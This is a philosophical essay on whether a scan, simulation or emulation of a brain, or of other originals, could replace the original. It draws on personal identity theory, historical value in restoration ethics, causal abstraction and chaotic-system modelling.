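# Whether a Digital Simulation or Record Can Replace an Original When We Do Not Know What Matters About It

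## Originals, records, simulations and what gives an original its value

A digital record or model contains the features its makers chose to capture. People already let such copies replace originals. For example, some archives photograph newspapers and then pulp them, and engineers crash a computer model of a car instead of a real one. Each replacement depends on a judgement about which features of the original matter. That judgement is easy when the purpose is narrow and people understand the original well. It is much harder for a living brain, because nobody has a settled account of which physical features of a brain produce memory, character or conscious experience. Someone copying a brain could therefore leave out something important and have no obvious way of finding out. Whether the copy can replace the brain is a question partly for neuroscience, partly about minds, and partly about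 what makes a thing worth keeping.

In an imaginary case, technicians scan the brain of a woman, Ruth, finely enough to show the synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. One person proposes to keep only the scan. Another proposes to build a running model from it, give the model a voice, and keep only that. Either proposal would mean giving up Ruth, or her preserved brain. With present methods, that decision comes before anyone can see how good the record is, because scanning destroys the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which laboratories fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and image the slices under an electron microscope. Researchers have done this with whole fly brains, but with only about a cubic millimetre of human cortex.

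### Record, simulation, emulation, duplicate

Ruth is the original, meaning the particular thing, organism or person that somebody proposes to replace. A stand-in is anything people use in place of an original for a stated purpose. Stand-ins differ a good deal in what they reproduce.

A record is stored information that does not itself run or respond. Ruth's scan is a record, however detailed it is, and so are her diary, X-rays and old voicemails.

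Simulations and emulations both run, and many writers use the two words interchangeably. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish them, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target when it starts from the same conditions and receives the same inputs, but it need not reproduce the internal causes of those outputs. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing the target's internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of biophysical detail.

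Their example is a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns in text, trained on one person's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but it would probably fail in situations unlike those in the diary, because the text does not contain the causal structure of the brain that produced it. If asked about a childhood memory the diarist never wrote down, the model would most likely invent something plausible, while a true emulation would retrieve the memory trace or report that there was none.

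Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the failure to an information bottleneck, and simple counting shows why a bottleneck matters. A diary of D bits is one of at most 2^D possible texts. If it takes N bits to tell the possible states of a brain apart, there are about 2^N such states. At least one diary text must then be compatible with at least 2^(N−D) of them, and no reader could tell from the text which of those brains wrote it. N is far larger than D. In *Classification of Approaches to Technological Resurrection*, a survey of proposals for reviving the dead, Turchin and Chernyakov estimate that a description of the brain's 100 trillion or so connections would fill about ten million gigabytes. A diary of a million words fills about six megabytes, more than a billion times less.

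The counting argument is limited because most arrangements of 100 trillion connections are not possible human brains, so general knowledge about brains already rules out most of the candidates. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, makes this point about reconstructive uploading, his term for rebuilding a person from scans, genetic material, video, writings and the testimony of friends. Given the constraints on human structure, he thinks it is not out of the question that a superintelligent AI could get a long way with limited records. Turchin and Chernyakov go further, citing an estimate of 2.5 gigabytes for a person's conscious memory, most of which they regard as garbage, and suggesting that the core of a personality might take a few megabytes. But they guess that a reconstruction would need somewhere between a gigabyte and a petabyte (a million gigabytes).

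They argue that the body replaces its atoms and people forget things overnight, yet nobody counts as a new person in the morning. This shows that some information is dispensable, but not which information. A range that spans six orders of magnitude suggests that we know very little about where the redundant detail stops. A night's sleep also removes only what a working brain discards, which may be quite unlike what a scanner misses.

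An emulation can also leave things out. Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models along seven dimensions. A model at the demanding end of their scale has a complete and verified connectome (a map of the synaptic connections between the neurons of a nervous system), diverse cell types, connections that grow and disappear, neurons with several separate compartments, interacting systems of neuromodulators (chemicals that change how neurons respond), coverage of roughly the whole body, and time steps of microseconds or less. They also set a minimum standard for calling a model an emulation, but warn that a model can meet it without being accurate. They treat faithfulness as a separate measure of how well the model's predictions match a biological reference.

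Their definition includes the words "at a chosen level", so one team could emulate Ruth at the level of whole neurons and another at the level of individual molecules, and both results would count as emulations. The two might still differ in something that Ruth would care about a great deal. Zanichelli and colleagues treat the question of which variables are essential as a strictly empirical one that modelling and experiment have yet to settle.

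A duplicate goes further than an emulation because it reproduces the original's physical constitution as well as its organization. Chalmers uses the thought experiment of a teletransporter, which builds a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person out of new matter. A duplicate of Ruth would have blood, hormones and a body temperature, while an emulation of her on a computer would have her brain's organization, to the chosen level of detail, in a different material. Nobody can make a duplicate of a person, but imagining one helps separate doubts about missing detail and unsuitable material, which a duplicate would remove, from doubts that would remain.

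### Causal structure and intervention

The difference between a simulation and an emulation depends on causal structure, which a car's fuel gauge can illustrate. Someone who watches the gauge for a month will see the needle and the car's remaining range fall together, but watching alone can't show whether one causes the other or something else causes both. Changing each part separately helps to find out. Pushing the needle to full by hand doesn't change how far the car can go, while adding petrol raises both the needle and the range.

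Pushing the needle and pouring the petrol are interventions. Each sets a variable from outside, whereas observation only reveals the variable's value. The car's causal structure is the pattern of what would change if somebody intervened on each of its parts.

Suppose a programmer writes a model that predicts the position of a fuel gauge's needle from the distance driven since the last fill-up. The model is right every time on ordinary days, although it doesn't represent the tank. One night a thief siphons off half the petrol. The needle drops, but the model still predicts the old reading. A second model might represent the fuel level, the rate of consumption and the float that moves the needle. The programmer could enter the theft as a loss of fuel, and this model would then predict the drop from its actual cause. Testing both models on a month of ordinary driving would not have revealed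 this difference.

Neuroscientists face the same problem. Zanichelli and colleagues note that models with different parameters often fit the same passive recordings of neural activity. They recommend adding perturbation experiments, such as using light to switch chosen neurons on or off (optogenetics) and observing how the rest of the network responds.

Much of a thing's causal structure is irrelevant to any given purpose. A car's upholstery fades in the sun and would burn in a fire, but a commuter can ignore both facts. The value-relevant causal structure is the part that the value in question depends on. Mechanics can list it for a car used for commuting, but nobody can list it for Ruth, and the list would vary with the reason for wanting her to continue.

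### Function, experience and history

People value an original for at least three sorts of reason. One is what it does. Ruth keeps the accounts of a housing co-operative, knows which tenants need a reminder, and gives her neighbours sound advice. Someone who values her only for this values a function, and anything that performed it as reliably would be an adequate replacement.

An original can also have value because of what it experiences, if it experiences anything. There is something it is like for Ruth to swim in cold water or to lie awake worrying. Chalmers regards conscious experience as central to what gives a life meaning and value, and says that survival without it would at best be "a sort of zombified existence". This kind of value exists for Ruth herself, whether or not she is useful to anyone else.

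The last is history, or more broadly particularity, which means being this thing with this past. Ruth brought up her son, but a newcomer with all her skills and the same capacity for pleasure would not have brought up anyone.

In ordinary life these reasons apply together, so people seldom have to say which of them they are relying on. With a copy, some can apply without the others. A bookkeeping program could take over Ruth's function without having any experience. A living duplicate could presumably have experiences like hers, but it would be newly made and would lack her history.

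### Why a history cannot pass to a copy

In *Faking Nature*, the philosopher Robert Elliot argued for historical value with an example from mining. A company wants to extract rutile, a titanium ore, from sand dunes that everyone agrees have value in themselves. It promises to rebuild the dunes exactly as they were, and concludes that any loss of value will be temporary. Elliot calls the underlying claim the restoration thesis, which says that creating something of equal value later makes up for destroying what had value before. The issue was being debated in Australia. A deputy prime minister had suggested that mining on Fraser Island could resume once the public understood how good the reclamation work was, while an official inquiry had found that successful replanting was irrelevant if the aim was to protect a natural area.

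Elliot grants that engineers could restore the dunes so well that close inspection would not reveal the restoration. He argues that the rebuilt dunes would still lack something, because people value natural places partly for how they came about. He supports this with two examples from art. In the first, a council wants to lay sewerage pipes where a fragile sculpture stands in his garden, and offers him a replica that the best experts could not tell from the original. Few owners would accept the replica as full compensation. In the second, someone gives him a Vermeer for his birthday, and he is disappointed to learn that it is an exact replica of a painting that no longer exists, even though this doesn't change how it looks.

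Elliot argues that the objection that two things alike in every detail must be equal in value begs the question, because it assumes that only a thing's present, internal properties can count. If origin also counts, no copy of the dunes or of Ruth can be good enough, however fine the scan, because a copy always has a different origin from the original.

He also holds that people can lose this kind of value without noticing. If a thief secretly swaps the real Vermeer for a perfect replica, the owner enjoys it as much as before but has still lost something. Ruth's family might be in a similar position with a defective emulation. However, if the emulation lacks a causal feature, some intervention would reveal the difference, even if nobody has thought of the right one yet. No test of the canvas could reveal that the replica lacks the original's history, which could only be discovered through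 outside evidence, such as a sales record or a witness to the theft.

Elliot claims that the replica is worth less than the original. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, went further and argued for a bias in favour of keeping what has value even when the replacement would be worth more. He distinguished valuing a thing as the particular valuable thing it is from valuing it only for the amount of value it has. In his example, which Nebel (2021) quotes in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, someone happily destroys a fine statue to make way for a slightly better one. On Cohen's view, that person has treated the statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value". Cohen added that some things matter because of their special relation to a particular person, and that people should accept some things as given and not try to reshape them.

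Elliot's examples show that people's preferences concern the world and not just their own feelings, so a successful deception leaves those preferences unsatisfied. An obvious objection is that these preferences are only sentiment. The owner wants the old sculpture and the son wants his own mother, but that gives a stranger no reason to agree. The examples do not fully answer this objection, because they leave open whether someone who lacks such a preference has reason to acquire it.

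Nebel, who is sympathetic to conservation, raises a related objection to Cohen. Suppose someone loses one of Princess Diana's dresses and in the process acquires another that is just as valuable in the same way. It isn't obvious that this person should regret the exchange, even if they value such dresses for their own sake. Nobody clings to a pleasant sensation when a slightly better one is available, or feels bound to preserve a sandcastle forever. So it takes more argument to show that replacing something is wrong because it is valuable for its own sake.

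The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whose view Nebel also discusses, bases a theory of preservation on sentiment. He argues that people have reason to preserve the valuable things they value, because valuing something involves attachment to it and nobody can be attached to a replacement that does not exist yet. On this account, Ruth's son has a reason that a stranger lacks. Nebel finds the account incomplete, since there seems to be reason to protect a wilderness that no one has ever visited. Nebel instead proposes that the reason to preserve a thing comes from what is good for that thing. This applies most naturally to people. Continued life is good for Ruth, and creating another person, however happy, would not benefit her.

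A more modest reply accepts that history has value but denies that this value must outweigh everything else. Elliot himself says that his argument does not conclusively rule out any particular mine, because other considerations may be decisive, and he allows that a restored landscape has real value, even if it has less than the original. A review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that contains Cohen's essay, describes his bias towards existing things as non-absolute. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that even someone who believes in always producing the most value can count historical significance as one source of value among others. The loss of a Vermeer would then count as a loss, but a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh it. This approach explains many of Cohen's cases, though some people will still feel that they have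 stronger reason to protect a historic thing than to bring about more of what makes it valuable.

In *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, Andrew Light (1998) rejected the comparison with forgery and argued that malicious restoration needs its own moral judgement. The purpose of a restoration seems to matter. The mining company offers its replica to get permission for the damage, while volunteers who replant a valley that somebody else stripped decades ago are not deceiving anyone or helping to justify any harm. Similarly, a family that builds a model of Ruth from her letters after an accident has done nothing against her, and does not need to claim that the model makes up for the loss. A promise of a model could be used to argue for disposing of her, and that argument would depend on this claim.

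### The same kind of experience and the same person

In Nebel's proposal, a good deal depends on whether the running model would be Ruth, because only then would its future be good for her. Chalmers separates the question of whether an upload (a mind transferred to a computer) would be conscious from the question of whether it would be the same person. Even if the upload were conscious, it might not be the same person.

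He shows this by imagining that Ruth has a twin who matches her molecule for molecule, with the same organization and the same kinds of conscious state. If somebody killed Ruth, the twin's survival would not keep her alive, and she would get little comfort from knowing that someone exactly like her would live on. Ruth would likewise survive the twin's death. The twins are qualitatively identical, meaning alike in every quality, but numerically they are two people. So even a perfect match in matter and organization does not guarantee that the copy is the original.

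Any further requirements depend on one's theory of personal identity. Biological theories require the survival of the brain or the organism. Psychological theories require the right kind of continuity of memory and other mental states. On closest-continuer theories, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, within certain limits. Chalmers tests these theories against different ways of carrying out the transfer.

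In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain, analyse it layer by layer and load the result into a computer model. In non-destructive uploading, a future scanner records everything without harming the brain, though he sees no such technology on the horizon. In gradual uploading, tiny devices attach themselves to neurons one by one. Each learns to imitate its neuron and then replaces it, until nothing biological is left.

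Non-destructive uploading supports a pessimistic argument. A man called Dave gets up from the table after the scan, and a conscious upload starts running in the next room. Chalmers calls the man BioDave and the upload DigiDave. It is natural to say that BioDave is Dave, with a claim to Dave's house and friends, and that DigiDave is an offshoot. But if DigiDave is not Dave while the body is alive, it is hard to see how destroying the body could turn him into Dave. Destructive uploading would then kill Dave and leave a digital twin.

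A closest-continuer theorist can reply that BioDave is the closest continuer while he exists, and that DigiDave takes that place once BioDave is gone. The drawback is that whether Dave survives then depends on what happens to somebody else. Chalmers thinks the optimist does better to treat the case as fission. Derek Parfit imagined a surgeon dividing a brain and putting the halves into two bodies. He argued that the original person is identical to neither resulting person, but stands to both in the relation that matters in survival. In the same sense, Dave might survive as both BioDave and DigiDave, which would leave a dispute over who owns his house.

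Gradual uploading supports the opposite conclusion. Chalmers imagines replacing one per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did. Dave is surely still Dave after the first month, and no later month seems different, so he is still Dave after a hundred months, when his brain is entirely artificial. Anyone who rejects this has to say either that replacing one per cent of a brain, or even a single neuron if the steps are smaller, can end a person's existence, or that survival comes in degrees and Dave gradually ceases to exist. Chalmers then shortens the process from years to hours, minutes and seconds, arguing that Dave would survive these versions too. At the limit, the whole brain is replaced at once, which is destructive uploading. A pessimist can answer that Dave's survival depended on the intermediate stages, just as a ship remains the same ship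 if its owners replace it plank by plank, but a second ship built from its plans is a different ship.

Since the two arguments have opposite conclusions, at least one is unsound, and Chalmers does not claim to know which. He leans towards optimism and regards gradual uploading as the safest form, but says he would hesitate before undergoing the destructive kind. Other philosophers are also divided. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that he cites, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives teletransportation with new matter, and 31 per cent thought it was death. Among supporters of a psychological theory, 67 per cent favoured survival and 22 per cent death, while among supporters of a biological theory, 12 per cent favoured survival and 70 per cent death. The survey did not ask about uploading.

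Turchin and Chernyakov doubt that the disagreement has any measurable content. They argue that if a perfect informational copy of Ruth might still fail to be Ruth, something other than information must carry her identity, and by definition no examination of the copy could detect it. This argument is too quick if the missing ingredient is continuity. The replica's canvas is indistinguishable from the Vermeer's, but the two paintings have different histories, which people can investigate. Similarly, someone who had watched the operation could say whether Ruth's brain changed piece by piece or a machine built the model from a file. But no observation gives us a reason to think that this difference decides whether she survives.

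A more detailed scan will not help with any of this, for the same reason that more detail could not turn the replica into a Vermeer. But function does not depend on origin, so a stand-in that reproduces enough of the causes of Ruth's good advice will keep giving good advice.

A copy could in principle replace an original valued for the kind of experience it has, just as it could replace one valued for what it does, though people disagree about how much the copy would have to reproduce. Functionalists, who hold that mental states depend on causal organization whatever material carries it, could in principle accept an emulation at the right level of detail. Someone who thinks that consciousness needs living tissue would reject every emulation on a computer but could still accept a living duplicate. Whether a particular stand-in succeeds depends on whether its makers captured the causal structure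 that produces the function or the experience.

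## When a model can stand in for its target

Claiming that a copy captured the right causal structure is easier than checking it. The fuel-gauge model that represents the tank is a simple example of what a check involves. Its purpose is to warn a driver before the petrol runs out. It has to work during events such as driving, refuelling and theft, but not during a fire. Somebody has to specify which number in the program corresponds to the litres in the tank and which to the position of the needle. A change to the car and the matching change to the program should then have matching results. The driver also has to decide how large an error is acceptable, and someone crossing a desert will accept less than someone who is always near a garage.

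A model can stand in for its target if it meets five conditions. It needs a fixed purpose, a stated range of inputs and interventions, a mapping between its variables and the target's, agreement under that mapping, and a tolerated error, but it does not need to resemble the target overall.

### A purpose and a type of use

In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) argues that there is little point in trying to confirm that a scientific model is true, because its makers usually know from the start that some of its assumptions are false. She proposes that scientists instead ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, and distinguishes two senses of "adequate".

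A model is adequate in a single instance if using it achieves the purpose. For example, a climate scientist might use a model to correctly conclude that greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950, even though the same model would often mislead her about other changes in the climate. A model is adequate for a type of use if people who use it in a given way, in given circumstances, are very likely to achieve the purpose. Parker's example is a program that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use to predict whether a storm surge will exceed hazardous levels at particular places on the coast within 48 hours.

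A model that replaces an original must be adequate for a type of use, not just for a single use. If Ruth's housing co-operative hands its accounts to a program, one correct year-end balance shows only that the program worked that year. The co-operative needs to know that the program will keep working, and in what circumstances. Parker's storm-surge forecasters can rely on their model only in a climate like today's and while their computers have power.

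Whether a model can stand in for its target also depends on who uses it and with what methods. Parker describes a computer model with a simplification that amplifies the errors forecasters commonly make when they estimate the starting conditions. The model fails with their usual method of estimation but might succeed with a different one. A purpose can also require that the model reach its answer in a certain way. Someone may want a prediction that is correct because the model took account of the main causes. The gauge model that used only distance travelled would not have met that requirement.

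### Translating between a model and its target

Researchers have formalized the mapping and the agreement as causal abstraction. They start with a causal model, which consists of variables, an equation for each variable that gives its value in terms of the others and outside influences, and a list of allowed interventions. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) uses an election to show how a detailed model and a coarser one can be consistent with each other. A campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements, and 99 people then vote for or against a proposal. The detailed model has a variable for each person's vote. The coarse model sorts the voters into three groups of 33, with everyone in a group responding to the advertisements in the same way, and keeps only the number of votes for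 the proposal in each group and which side won.

There are two ways to find out what the first advertisement would do to the group totals. An analyst can run the advertisement in the detailed model, collect 99 votes, and add them up. Or she can run it in the coarse model and read the totals directly. If intervening and then translating always gives the same result as translating and then intervening, the coarse model is an abstraction of the detailed one. In symbols, for every allowed intervention i and every setting u of the outside influences,

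τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)).

Here M_L is the detailed model and M_H the coarse one. The function τ translates detailed states into coarse states, τ_U does the same for outside influences, and ω translates interventions. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gave an earlier version for models that involve chance, in which both routes must lead to the same probability distribution. It also requires the translation to preserve the order of interventions. If a person can take out one light bulb and then a second, the coarse model must allow the second step without undoing the first.

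Their example of a translation that fails is total cholesterol. Doctors once treated the total amount of cholesterol in the blood as a cause of heart disease, and tested this with diets that changed it. Raising the total increased heart disease in some trials and reduced it in others. According to the medical consensus that Rubenstein and colleagues cite, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) is harmful and high-density lipoprotein (HDL) is protective. Suppose, for simplicity, that a patient's risk score is LDL minus HDL, and that the patient starts with 100 units of each, for a total of 200 and a score of 0. A diet that adds 20 units of either one raises the total to 220, but the score becomes +20 if the diet adds LDL and −20 if it adds HDL. Setting total cholesterol to 220 therefore has no definite effect on risk, and a more sophisticated equation based on the total would not change that.

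Adding two causes together isn't always a mistake. If the harm depended on the sum of LDL and HDL, total cholesterol would be a good variable, because it would not matter how a diet reached a given total. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) makes the same point about a case of this form. An investigator has to know what each component does before merging them. A scan of Ruth's brain that counted synapses without separating those that excite a neuron from those that inhibit it would make the same mistake as measuring only total cholesterol.

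The list of allowed interventions matters as much as the translation. The coarse election model has no counterpart for changing one particular voter's vote, so it works only if nobody asks about such a change. Beckers and Halpern give another case from physics. The detailed model contains an object's mass, speed and height, while the coarse model contains only its kinetic energy, ½mv², and potential energy, 9.81mh. An object with a mass of 1, a speed of 1 and a height of 1 has energies of 0.5 and 9.81. Doubling only the mass doubles both energies. But setting the mass alone doesn't determine either energy, since any combination of the two remains possible at some speed and height. Under the rules of the translation, doubling the mass therefore counts as doing nothing in the coarse model, which then wrongly predicts no change. The two models agree again if the only allowed intervention is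 to set mass, speed and height together.

Without interventions, almost any model can pass as an exact transformation of another under the 2017 definition. Beckers and Halpern imagine two models with nothing in common, each of which only ever runs from a single starting condition. If we map every state of each model to the other's one outcome, each counts as an exact transformation of the other. They regard this as a defect and tighten the definition so that the match has to hold for every setting of the outside influences. Their example also shows how little a single undisturbed run reveals. Ruth's family would be close to this situation if they compared her with a copy using one recorded conversation.

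### How much error to accept

Outside mathematics, a model rarely agrees exactly with its target. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, argue that high-level scientific models are in general only approximate abstractions. The ideal gas law, for example, is slightly wrong about every real gas but still very useful. In their main example, the detailed model contains wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at many points across the equatorial Pacific, and the coarse model reduces these to one variable for the wind and one for the sea. Climate researchers found a coarse model in which one state of the sea variable matched El Niño, but its predictions were only approximate.

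Beckers and colleagues measure the error by comparing the results of the two routes for each allowed intervention and each setting of the outside influences. The error is the largest difference under the most favourable translation of those influences. If the error is at most α, the coarse model is an approximate abstraction with tolerance α. A tolerance of zero means the abstraction is exact. They include interventions on several variables at once because some models differ only when two variables change together.

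Judging a model by its worst case can be too strict. A model of ordinary heating would predict poorly if somebody "set the room to 70°F" by superheating one corner and freezing the rest until the average was right, but a heater with a fan is very unlikely to do this. Beckers and colleagues therefore define a measure that weights the error from each way of carrying out an intervention by its probability, and another that gives the probability of an error above some threshold. The choice of measure matters because a bookkeeping program with a tiny average error could still lose track of everybody's rent once in ten years.

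Someone also has to decide which differences count towards the error. If the variables include a person's height and gender, one researcher may give gender a weight of zero because it doesn't interest her, and another may do the same with height. Beckers and colleagues let this choice depend on the application. A feature missing from the list of variables also has a weight of zero, although nobody chose that weight.

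### Four devices and one small machine

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, describe a toy system that shows how a device can pass one kind of test and fail the next. They designed it for the dispute over whether a simulated brain could be conscious, but it has only two bits, x and y. At each step the system receives an input of 0 or 1. The new x is the old y, and the new y is the old x XOR the input. XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The output is x.

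Suppose the machine starts with x and y both at 0, written (0,0), and receives the inputs 1, 0, 1. It passes through the states (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (0,0), so its outputs are 0, 0, 1, 0. With the inputs 1, 1, 1, it passes through (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (1,0), so its outputs are 0, 0, 1, 1.

Now suppose the inputs are again 1, 0, 1, but after the first step, when the state is (0,1), an experimenter sets y to 0. The state becomes (0,0), stays there after the next input, and ends at (0,1). The outputs are 0, 0, 0, 0. Without the change to y, the third output would have been 1.

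The simplest imitation is a recording of one run. It plays back 0, 0, 1, 0 whatever the inputs are, so nobody can tell it from the machine while the inputs are 1, 0, 1. But it fails when the inputs change. With 1, 1, 1, it still ends in 0, while the machine would end in 1.

A lookup table does better, because its maker works out in advance what the machine would output after every possible sequence of inputs up to a chosen length and stores the answers. For up to three inputs, the table needs 15 entries, including one for the output before any input arrives. For up to 30 inputs, it needs more than two billion, while the machine still uses two bits. The table gives the correct output for every sequence up to the chosen length, so no test of inputs and outputs within that limit can distinguish it from the machine. But the table contains no y, so an experimenter cannot set y to 0 in it.

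The table has to keep track of the inputs so far, and if the machine started at (0,0), y is the XOR of every second input, counting back from the latest. Someone might therefore say that the table contains y implicitly. An experimenter who calculated that y was 1 could make it 0 by changing the latest stored input. In the example, she would change the stored 1 to a 0, and the table would then produce 0, 0, 0, 0, as it should. However, she would have to calculate y herself, because no part of the table holds its value or uses it to produce the next state. Kanai and Ma argue that an interpreter has imposed this kind of mapping on the table unless the table's own workings support it. A table that physically stored and updated y would meet that condition, but it would then be a machine of the right kind and no longer a mere table.

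An unfolded circuit is a closer imitation. It has separate components for x and y at each time step, up to a fixed number of steps, and signals flow only forwards. Each component computes its value only once. The circuit gives the right outputs for any input sequence up to its length, which has made such circuits important in arguments about whether theories of consciousness are testable. It also responds correctly to the intervention described above. If the experimenter sets the component for y at step one to 0, the outputs become 0, 0, 0, 0.

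The difference appears if she wants to hold y at 0 from then on. In the original machine, a single adjustment to y at step one gives the outputs 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, whereas holding y at 0 gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. To hold y at 0 in the circuit, she has to fix a separate component for each step. She also cannot track the current value of y by attaching a meter to one component, because a different component represents y at each step.

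The last device has two physical registers, one for x and one for y, which it overwrites at each step according to the rule. It may be made of quite different materials from the original machine. An experimenter can set, hold or read either register, with the same consequences as in the original.

| Device | Correct on inputs 1, 0, 1 | Correct on every input sequence | Correct after setting y once | Has one lasting y to hold or read |
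|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording of one run | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lookup table | Yes | Yes, up to its length | No | No |
| Unfolded circuit | Yes | Yes, up to its length | Yes | No |
| Two-register machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The circuit's failure is the most debatable entry in the table. A causal model of the two-register machine with a separate variable for each bit at each step has exactly the same equations as the circuit. If fixing y at steps one, two and three also counts as the counterpart of holding the register, the two devices match. Kanai and Ma reject this because they require interventions to correspond one to one, so that a single lasting component in one system corresponds to a single lasting component in the other. They leave open whether a lasting component matters for consciousness. It matters to a repairer who has to find the faulty part, though not to a user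 who only sees the outputs.

### Boundary equivalence and mechanism equivalence

Two systems have boundary equivalence if they give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. The original machine, the two-register machine and an ideal lookup table all have it. Two systems have mechanism equivalence if they also respond alike when someone intervenes on their corresponding internal parts and reads them out. Of the four devices, only the two-register machine has mechanism equivalence with the original. Kanai and Ma treat boundary equivalence as a special case in which one may change only the input and read only the output.

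Testing at the boundary can reveal quite a lot. In the toy machine, the current output is x and the next is y, so an observer who knows the rule can work out which state the machine was in from two consecutive outputs. Each of the four states leads to a different pair of outputs, so any device with the same behaviour has to distinguish at least four situations. But the observer can't tell from this whether the device does so with two registers, a long row of components or a huge table.

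The co-operative needs only Ruth's function, so boundary equivalence is enough. Someone who thinks Ruth's experience depends on what happens between the inputs and outputs needs mechanism equivalence, at least for the parts involved.

Mechanism equivalence requires corresponding parts, so we need to determine what counts as a part. To address this, Kanai and Ma distinguish three relations, which are simulation, implementation and intrinsic realization. A computer simulates a storm when people interpret its numbers as pressure, temperature and wind speed, so simulation depends on an observer. A physical system implements a computation when its physical states correspond to the computation's states and change in step with them over the whole range of inputs and disturbances, not just in one run. But an observer could still obtain this correspondence by grouping physical states in a contrived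 way. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this possibility to argue that, with a suitable mapping, almost any physical object implements any computation. Kanai and Ma therefore define intrinsic realization more strictly, requiring that the states in the correspondence be the system's own.

They set out several conditions for this. Physical processes in the system must carry it from one group of states to the next, and interventions must change the groups in a lawful way. Relabelling the variables must make no difference, and the groups must differ in what they do, not just in name. The present group, the intervention and the input must together determine the next group. Grouping the toy machine's states by x alone fails this last condition, because (0,0) and (0,1) fall into the same group but the next x is 0 from one and 1 from the other. Like total cholesterol, this grouping discards information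 that affects what happens next.

In Kanai and Ma's full definition, a candidate realizes its target if the two systems' states, inputs, interventions and readouts match one to one and their responses also match. The candidate must also include any part of the body or surroundings that belongs to the target's organization. They then prove that the candidate shares any property of the target that depends only on this organization. They acknowledge that the proof follows almost immediately from the definitions. The hard question is whether a given property depends only on the target's organization, which can't be determined from the theorem.

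Kanai and Ma work out the framework's mathematics only for systems with a finite number of states, separate time steps and no randomness. They also consider exact equivalence too strong a demand for real systems, because brains are noisy, continuous and always changing. They instead propose a tolerance similar to that of Beckers and colleagues. If two systems differ in organization by less than ε, and the property in question never changes by more than L times the change in organization, then the systems differ in that property by less than L × ε. With an L of 2 and an ε of 0.01, the difference is below 0.02.

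The guarantee depends on an L they assume exists and on a distance measure they do not specify. They concede that if small microphysical differences can produce large differences in experience, the distance must include those microphysical variables. They also have no rule for choosing the right level of detail when a system has several legitimate groupings at different scales, and no full method for extracting the groupings from an arbitrary physical system. So the theorem on approximate copies can't help someone who does not yet know what to measure.

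### Models that drift

Some systems appear to rule out stand-ins altogether. In a chaotic system, paths that start from almost identical points separate exponentially. The standard example is the Lorenz system, three linked equations that began as a simplified model of convection. A Lyapunov time is the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. An initial error of 1 per cent reaches the size of the whole signal after about 4.6 Lyapunov times. Making the initial measurement a hundred times more accurate only extends this to about 9.2. *Physics is the Best Teacher* (2026) states that no prediction stays aligned with the true path beyond a few Lyapunov times.

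If the purpose is to predict the path far ahead, then every model fails. But many chaotic systems settle onto an attractor, a limited set of states among which they keep moving, and a model can reproduce how the system behaves there. *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (2026) explains that when such a system is ergodic, each path eventually visits every part of the attractor and all paths share the same long-run statistics. For a measured quantity k, the expected value equals its average along one very long path:

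E[k] = lim (t→∞) (1/t) ∫₀ᵗ k(x(t′)) dt′.

An error in the starting point ruins the prediction of where the system will be on a given day, but does not affect the prediction of how often it will be in each state. *DySLIM* (Schiff, Wan and colleagues, 2024) calls this distribution of states the invariant measure, because the system's motion leaves it unchanged.

The five conditions fit this case if the outcome to be matched is the distribution of states rather than the state at a particular moment. *Physics is the Best Teacher* includes a test of this kind. It starts each model from 500 initial states, runs it for 50 Lyapunov times, and discards the first five. It then compares the remaining 450,000 states with the same number from a highly accurate solution of the equations.

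A model that drifts from its target's path may not preserve the target's long-run statistics. *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* (2024) reports that models trained on data from the Lorenz system can have small prediction errors and still give the wrong long-run averages. Each step is nearly right, but together the steps produce a different pattern of motion. In *Watch your neighbors* (2026), learned models settle into long-run distributions that may differ from that of the data. With a standard training method, the mismatch grew as the researchers added more noise to the training data. Methods designed to preserve the structure of the attractor reduced the mismatch.

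A model can also match a system's statistics without reproducing its dynamics. A program that picked states at random from a long record of the Lorenz system would get the averages almost exactly right, but each state would be unrelated to the one before. Checking how one state follows another would reveal this. Even a model that passed that check might respond wrongly if someone changed one of the forces on the system, because the check only compares undisturbed runs.

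If brains are chaotic in the relevant ways, a faithful emulation of Ruth would soon be thinking different thoughts from hers. So would a molecule-for-molecule duplicate after the slightest disturbance. Her family could not reasonably reject a copy merely because it ordered tea on an afternoon when she would have had coffee. They might reasonably ask for the same tendencies, such as her patience with her son and her bad temper before breakfast, but they would have to say which tendencies, over what period, and in response to which events.

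### Good for one purpose and useless for another

A model can be unfit for one estimate and acceptable for another. A weather model that has drifted from the actual weather can't be used to predict whether it will rain on a picnic three months from now, but it may work very well for estimating how often picnics get rained off. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists excluded some of the CMIP6 group of climate models, or gave them less weight, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

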